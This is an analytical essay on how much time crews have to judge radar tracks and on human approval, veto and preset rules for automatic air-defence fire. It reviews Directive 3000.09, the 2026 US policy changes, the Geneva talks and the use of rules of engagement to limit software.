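A rule requiring two independent sources protects a friendly aircraft only if the crew has time to consult them. That time depends mostly on how far away the object is when the radar first detects it. For anything flying low, the curve of the Earth limits this distance.

### From the radar horizon to the last moment to launch

Radio waves travel almost in straight lines, so an object near the surface stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. In ordinary weather the atmosphere bends the waves slightly downwards, which puts the radar's horizon about 15% beyond the straight-line one. The distance in kilometres is roughly

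R = 4.12 × (√h + √k)

where h is the height of the radar and k the height of the object, both in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile flying at 5 metres, this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres.

Suppose that the defenders must intercept the missile at least 5 kilometres away. The time from its appearance to the last useful moment to launch is

t = (R − D) / v − D / u

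where D is the 5 kilometres, v is the missile's speed and u is the interceptor's speed. The formula takes the time the missile needs to reach the interception point and subtracts the interceptor's own flight time. The table assumes an interceptor that flies at 900 metres a second. All the speeds are illustrative and do not describe particular weapons.

| Step | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
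|---|---|---|
| Missile flies from 27.6 km to 5 km | 75.3 s | 25.1 s |
| Less the interceptor's flight of 5 km | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| Time for everything before launch | 69.7 s | 19.5 s |
| Less time to confirm a track | 12 s | 12 s |
| Less time for IFF and classification | 5 s | 5 s |
| Time left for a person | 52.7 s | 2.5 s |

The 12 seconds allow for an antenna that turns once every four seconds and a computer that needs three detections to confirm a track. The five seconds for IFF and classification are a guess. On these figures, a person has time for a short radio call when facing the slower missile, but barely has time to read the label when facing the faster one.

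Better equipment or a better radar position can lengthen these times. A radar that confirmed the track in one second instead of 12 would leave a person 13.5 seconds with the faster missile. Moving the original radar to a hill 100 metres high would help more, because it would extend the horizon to about 50 kilometres and leave 28 seconds with the faster missile and 129 with the slower one. A commander who wants a person to examine each track can also gain time by getting tracks from a radar aircraft.

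Keeping time for a second shot leaves a person less time to decide. If the crew wants to fire, spend five seconds checking the result and fire again, the first interception has to happen about 8 kilometres away. Against the slower missile, the first launch has to come 14 seconds earlier, which leaves a person 39 seconds instead of 53. Against the faster one, the crew would have to launch when the missile was 29 kilometres away, before it had come over the horizon.

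Crews usually have much more time to decide about aircraft, because aircraft fly higher and radar can detect them farther away. The same radar could detect an aircraft flying at an altitude of 300 metres from about 90 kilometres away. If the aircraft approached at 250 metres a second, the crew would have five and a half minutes before the last moment to launch an interceptor. The silent aircraft, detected at 100 kilometres, gives them just over six minutes. The argument for automatic fire at missiles skimming the sea therefore doesn't extend to most aircraft. An aircraft with a long-range missile is a partial exception. If it is detected at 100 kilometres and can release its missile from 80 kilometres, it will do so 80 seconds after detection. An interceptor would take 89 seconds to fly that far, so even one launched immediately would arrive too late to prevent the release.

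A wrong label can also make time seem shorter than it is. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide because the computer had classified the returning jet as a missile aimed at them.

### Approving each shot, holding a veto or deciding beforehand

Semi-automatic engagement requires a person to approve each shot, while automatic engagement lets a supervisor veto shots. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) calls these arrangements "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". A commander can also set the conditions for engagement beforehand and let the system apply them without anyone examining each track.

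The operator has the same evidence and the same number of seconds whether he must approve an engagement or can only veto it, so the two policies lead to different results only for tracks that he has no time to examine.

Suppose that during a raid the computer proposes to fire at 20 tracks, of which ten are missiles and ten are mislabelled friendly aircraft. The operator has time to examine six of each. He confirms all six missiles, recognises four of the six friendly aircraft and mistakes the other two for missiles.

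| Arrangement | What a person can check | Missiles fired at | Friendly aircraft fired at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | The track's behaviour, IFF and any report that arrives in time | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Veto | The same, for the tracks he reaches | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Conditions set beforehand | The area, the flight schedule, the class of target and where wreckage would fall | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

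These invented figures assume that the operator is equally careful whether he has to approve a launch or can only veto it. Automation bias could make him accept more of the wrong labels in both cases. A veto also leaves a poorer record, because it doesn't show whether an operator who pressed nothing agreed with the launch or never looked at the track.

Large raids make it harder to examine every track. If eight of the slower missiles come over the horizon together, one operator has between six and seven seconds for each. The operator could save time by approving all eight as a group, but could then also approve a friendly jet flying close to them without examining it separately. The system would still count as semi-autonomous under American policy, because the definition allows a person to select "specific target groups" as well as individual targets.

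A designer can give the operator more time to veto by making the system wait until the last useful moment to fire. Against the slower missile, this gives the operator the full 53 seconds, but the ship loses its chance of a second shot. The right choice depends on how often the interceptor misses and how often friendly aircraft fly nearby.

Deciding beforehand leaves hours for checking, but only things that will stay the same can be checked. Two American weapons described by CNAS illustrate this limit. CAPTOR, a mine fielded in 1979, waited in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. There were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon, could search 62 square miles (160 square kilometres) for missile launchers. The Pentagon tested it successfully but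 never fielded it because Pentagon leaders worried about unintended attacks, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer. An air-defence battery resembles CAPTOR when it guards closed airspace against ballistic missiles, but is closer to LOCAAS when it fires automatically at unidentified aircraft in open airspace.

CNAS also argues that better software could reduce misidentification, and suggests that it might have prevented the loss of Flight 655 by combining the data for an overloaded crew. This is plausible for the IFF error, because a program could have compared the distance to the source of the Mode 2 reply with the distance to the airliner and rejected the match. A program that only recommended firing would not have helped in this way.

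### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't prescribe any of these arrangements. CNAS points out that some readers wrongly take the directive to require a person in or on the loop throughout every engagement. A commander may exercise that judgement when turning on an automatic mode.

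A policy that requires "appropriate" human judgement is flexible, which makes sense because the same battery may have six minutes to judge an aircraft and less than three seconds to judge a missile. But a crew can't tell from the word "appropriate" when it has delegated too much. For example, a commander who leaves automatic mode on for a week could claim to have exercised judgement when turning it on.

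A system must also complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. Its display must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. In 2003, a Patriot officer ordered launchers to "ready" without expecting one to fire, so Patriot would probably have failed the requirement to make these actions clear. The crew of USS Gettysburg, who didn't know that their IFF was faulty, needed better feedback on its status.

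Senior officials must also approve new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures can require a new review.

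Much of air defence is exempt from this senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised systems that engage "materiel targets" (equipment) to protect a crewed base or ship against sudden or massed attacks. The launcher can be some distance from the base it protects. Semi-autonomous systems are exempt too. In 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. An analyst told Breaking Defense that this would make it easier to develop armed robots. Exempt systems must still meet the design and testing requirements, and officials are supposed to document why the exemption applies.

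The exemption fits a gun that shoots at incoming missiles. It is harder to apply to the silent aircraft, which is equipment but may carry people. If "materiel" includes crewed aircraft, a system could avoid the senior review even though its mistakes might kill a planeload of passengers. Limiting the exemption to uncrewed targets would formally solve this problem, but Patriot could still mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile. Reviewers would therefore need to consider what the system might hit by mistake as well as its intended targets.

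Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and noted that it revised the 2012 policy but did not change it radically. The most serious gap for air defence concerns identification, because a system that waits for a person's command to fire counts as semi-autonomous even if software has chosen every label on the screen. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a separate weapon system. This would bring the identification software, where the errors over Kuwait began, under review along with the launcher.

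### The update ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the 2023 edition still appears to be the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have revised it without announcing the change.

The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for testing and for systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and correct them when necessary. That definition fits a veto better than approval of each shot, and the memorandum doesn't use the phrase "human judgment". The order therefore lets the Pentagon weaken that phrase but doesn't require it to.

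A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire involving autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, as well as software that only recommends targets. Including that software was sensible, because a crew with a minute to decide may have little besides its recommendation to rely on. Gallego also worried that a 90-day deadline left too little time to analyse the risks.

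The dispute is partly about definitions, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing terms instead of replacing them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive lacks specific protocols for testing AI. The 2023 edition requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles and requires the department's chief AI officer to issue guidance on testing, but a crew would learn little from either requirement about how often a particular classifier mistakes a jet for a missile.

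The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, and says that fast-moving wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This can be true only if "AI" excludes older rule-based software, because Patriot and Aegis have had automatic modes since the 1980s.

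ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order that the defence secretary signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. A military service may not repeat another's safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The order does not change the rules for using the weapons. Avoiding duplicate reviews is reasonable if officials define "the same use" narrowly, because a turret that is safe at a desert outpost may be dangerous beside an airport, where it has to recognise light aircraft as well as drones.

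### The Geneva talks and systems aimed at objects

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its expert group met in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) reports that the group agreed on a definition at its 2026 meetings. The definition resembles the American one, but covers only systems able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without an operator's intervention.

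Lundgren and Wood consider this definition too broad, because wreckage from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground, so even a system designed only to hit objects may qualify. Patriot may qualify more directly, because the definition refers to what a system can do, and Patriot has already killed the crews of aircraft that it misclassified as missiles. A broad definition would be a serious problem if the treaty banned everything that met it, but not necessarily if the treaty set different rules for different uses.

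The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

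Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. The difference may mean that some governments want an agreement but haven't decided whether it should bind them. Under the consensus rule, a single objection can block either group.

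The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. A system that shoots at missiles would normally fall into the restricted group, so the Red Cross's position would allow automatic missile defence within limits on place, time and target.

The American exemption has some of the same limits, since it covers only supervised, local defence against equipment. The two positions are therefore closer on missile defence than they appear in the argument over a treaty. They differ over whether the limits should be binding, and the Pentagon can change its own directive at any time.

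Defence against aircraft would be much harder to settle. A battery set to fire at any fast, unidentified aircraft targets an object, but its commander can expect people to be aboard. The ban on unpredictable weapons raises a similar question, because Patriot's software may behave predictably against ballistic missiles and unpredictably in mixed air traffic, as Hawley's early studies found. A treaty that classified the whole weapon as predictable or unpredictable would get one of these cases wrong. Regulating each mode against each class of target would work better.

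### Using rules of engagement to regulate the AI

Rules of engagement can regulate a system at that level of detail. *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, proposes using them for military AI because they are specific and concrete but also flexible. It describes them as particularly useful for regulating human control and how people and machines work together. The rules tell commanders and crews which functions they may hand to software, where, and on whose authority, so the machine doesn't need to be able to read them.

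For the air base, an invented set might look like this.

| Function | May software do it alone? | Where and when | Who may change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form tracks and send IFF interrogations | Yes | Everywhere | Battery commander |
| Label a track suspect | Yes | Everywhere | Battery commander |
| Label a track hostile | Only if it is falling steeply from above 30 km | Eastern sector | Base commander |
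| Launch at such a track | Yes, unless a person stops it | Eastern sector, in closed airspace, for up to two hours | Base commander |
| Launch at anything else | No | Nowhere | Joint force commander |

Under these rules, software could interrogate the silent aircraft, label it suspect and alert the crew, but a person would have to label it hostile and order the launch. Automatic launch requires a measured path that no airliner or fighter can follow, so wrongly labelling a descending jet a "missile" would not be enough to trigger it. Closing the airspace keeps other aircraft away from an interceptor launched at a false track. In April 2003, one such interceptor homed in on a friendly fighter.

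The same rules would leave the base almost defenceless against the 900-metre-a-second missile in the first example. The missile flies too low for the rules to allow an automatic shot, and a person has only 2.5 seconds to approve one. The base commander could ask for another rule covering very fast, low objects from one direction, or move the radar to higher ground and keep the requirement for approval. With rules written this way, an identifiable officer at least has to make that choice before the missile appears.

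A time limit should relax the requirement for human approval only within a class of target that the commander has already judged suitable for automatic fire. A rule based on time alone, such as requiring approval when more than 30 seconds remain and launching automatically otherwise, would be dangerous near low-flying friendly aircraft. A friendly helicopter that came out from behind a hill 8 kilometres away would qualify for automatic fire because the radar had detected it late, when the crew had the least evidence about it.

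Rules of engagement are easier to change than a directive or a treaty, which is useful when closed airspace reopens. But a commander under pressure can also loosen them within hours. The rules can forbid a function that testers have found unreliable, but evidence that the remaining functions work has to come from the testing that the directive requires.

Secrecy is another weakness. An airline deciding whether to fly past a battery would not know whether the battery's automatic mode was on, and a neighbouring state could not check what limits applied. An agreement in Geneva could require every government's rules of engagement to limit area, duration and type of target, but governments would still have to rely largely on trust that others were complying.
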